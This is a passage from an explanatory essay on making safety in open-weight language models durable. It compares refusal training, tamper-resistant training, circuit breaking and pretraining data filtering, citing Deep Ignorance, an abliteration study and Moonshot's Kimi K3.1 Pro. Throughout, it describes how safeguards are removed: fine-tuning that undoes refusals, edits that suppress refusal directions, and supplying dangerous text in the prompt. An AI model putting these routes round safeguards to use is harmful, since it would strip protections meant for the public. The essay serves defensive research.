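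Another measure from the same experiment is hard to reconcile with this success. On the test where only 0.85% of attacks succeeded, 21% of replies apparently received the highest harm rating, 5. The average rating of 1.85 is consistent with that, since it is about what would result if the other 79% scored 1. Either the two judges disagreed widely or one of the measures doesn't capture what it should.

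The penalty can help a company that wants to customise a model without damaging it, but someone who downloads the weights and wants to damage the model can simply train without the penalty. Preserving the geometry also preserves whatever the model did before, which isn't enough for a model like Mistral-7B that already answers half of harmful requests.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain something usually still knows it. We can use the Ben-David bound to describe the difference between refusing and not knowing, although applying it here is an inference that none of these papers makes.

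As before, harmless requests are the source domain and harmful ones are the target. An error is now any failure to give a correct and useful answer. The family of predictors contains every model reachable from the released weights with a given amount of further training. λ is again the lowest sum of error rates on the two domains that any single model in the family achieves.

Refusal training separates the two domains, harmful and harmless requests. This makes the discrepancy large and lets the model fail on harmful requests while it does well on harmless ones. But λ stays small, because a short training run is enough to produce a model that answers both kinds well. If later training removes the separation, or makes the model ignore it, the old abilities carry over.

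Filtering the training data works on λ instead. If the model never learned the material, no nearby model does well on the harmful domain. By the definition of λ, every model in the family satisfies

ε(harmful) ≥ λ − ε(harmless)

Suppose the best reachable model fails on 5% of harmless requests and 70% of harmful ones, so λ is 75%. Any reachable model that fails on 10% of harmless requests must fail on at least 65% of harmful ones. Matching the activations can't change this, because the inequality doesn't contain the discrepancy.

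The protection from filtering lasts only as long as the family of models stays the same. With enough further training on the missing subject, someone can reach models that know it, which lowers λ. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how much training that takes.

### Earlier attempts to make safety training permanent

In 2024, researchers tried to achieve this kind of durability through training after pretraining. Tamper-resistant training simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Representation noising pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, so that they retain less information for later training to use.

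*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews later tests of such methods and reports that further training could consistently undo them within several hundred steps, and often sooner. It cites two evaluations of tamper-resistant training, one by Che and colleagues and one by a group led by Qi. Both found that the method held up poorly under fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

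For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking, which an earlier benchmark had ranked as the most durable method of this kind. It trains the model so that activations for harmful text become perpendicular to what they were, while activations for harmless text stay the same. When they then fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia articles, which have no special connection to the suppressed subject, the protection quickly failed. We would expect this failure if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

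### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would be harder to corrupt. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training, but some never saw documents about biology that could be used in weapons.

The filter first selects documents that contain at least two words or phrases from a list of technical terms, and a small classifier then decides which of these to remove. Most documents never reach the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every selected document. This discards about 8% of the pretraining documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

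The standard test of the models' knowledge consists of four-way multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it got 50% right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

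On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. To test whether the filter's effect would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the subject it had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

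These results fit the argument about λ, since further training has to teach the filtered model the subject, not just remove its refusals. But the unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. A larger model with far more training might learn the missing facts faster or infer them from related fields, so the same filter could be less durable in that model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, by adding rewritten documents full of errors to the last phase of pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which improved their guesses.

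### Mixing several ingredients into pretraining

Developers can also change how the training data presents dangerous subjects without removing them entirely. In this approach, called safety pretraining, they filter out unsafe text, rewrite some of it as educational or cautionary material, label harmful passages, and add conversations in which an assistant refuses.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model given different combinations of these treatments. Each version received 50 harmful and 50 harmless questions before and after an edit meant to suppress refusal. The version with all the treatments lost the fewest refusals. Adding either labels or refusals to the filtered and rewritten data also reduced the loss. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful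 requests than any other before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterward.

So a model that refuses often does not necessarily refuse robustly, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found. Agnihotri and colleagues think that the combined treatments spread safety cues over more of the model's representations, making the cues harder to remove, but they didn't measure that spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of their versions used refusals as the only treatment.

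The study is weaker evidence about durability than *Deep Ignorance*. It measures whether models refuse, not what they know, and it involves no further training. According to the paper, the edit removes a direction derived from the spread of activations within each class after subtracting the class means, so surviving it may differ from surviving ablation of the refusal direction. Qwen3, an ordinary chat model with none of these treatments, lost no refusals, so the edit may have missed what some models rely on to refuse.

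### A partial cut in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights and roughly 3 trillion parameters. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

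| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the released model does score below DeepSeek's.

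The effect may be small partly because the cuts came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot couldn't have removed anything the base had already learned in pretraining.

The subject may also matter. The biology test requires particular facts, which a model is unlikely to get right if they were not in its training data. Finding and exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time. In terms of the bound, the best predictor for ordinary programming is a fairly good predictor for hacking, so removing hacking examples raises λ only a little.

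Relying on refusal instead probably wouldn't have worked well either. TechInformed reports that when government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot's figures don't show how much further training would restore the skills that the cuts removed from K3.1 Pro.

### Where filtering stops working

A model doesn't need to have memorised a fact if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. In the bound, adding the abstract changes the target domain to one where the model's general reading ability is enough, so λ is small again.

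Circuit breaking helped here because it impaired the model's ability to use dangerous material even when that material was in the prompt. Combining the two methods also protected better against some other attacks. But none of the models withstood further training on the subject together with the relevant text in the prompt.

This matters less when people can find the dangerous information with a search engine and read it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in that case. A non-expert could easily answer their questions with the abstract at hand. A strong model might add more when someone has to combine many sources or adapt a published method, but these questions don't test that.

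Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It can remove specialised facts, but a model needs no rare knowledge to write a threatening letter or a convincing scam. These tasks use ordinary writing skills, which a developer couldn't filter out without ruining the model, so preventing them still depends mostly on refusal.

Finally, filtering takes knowledge away from everyone. Removing virology that could help an attacker also leaves the model less able to help a researcher design a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material, which the model would read when needed. This works only if the company runs the model itself, because once the weights are public, anyone can give the model the same documents.
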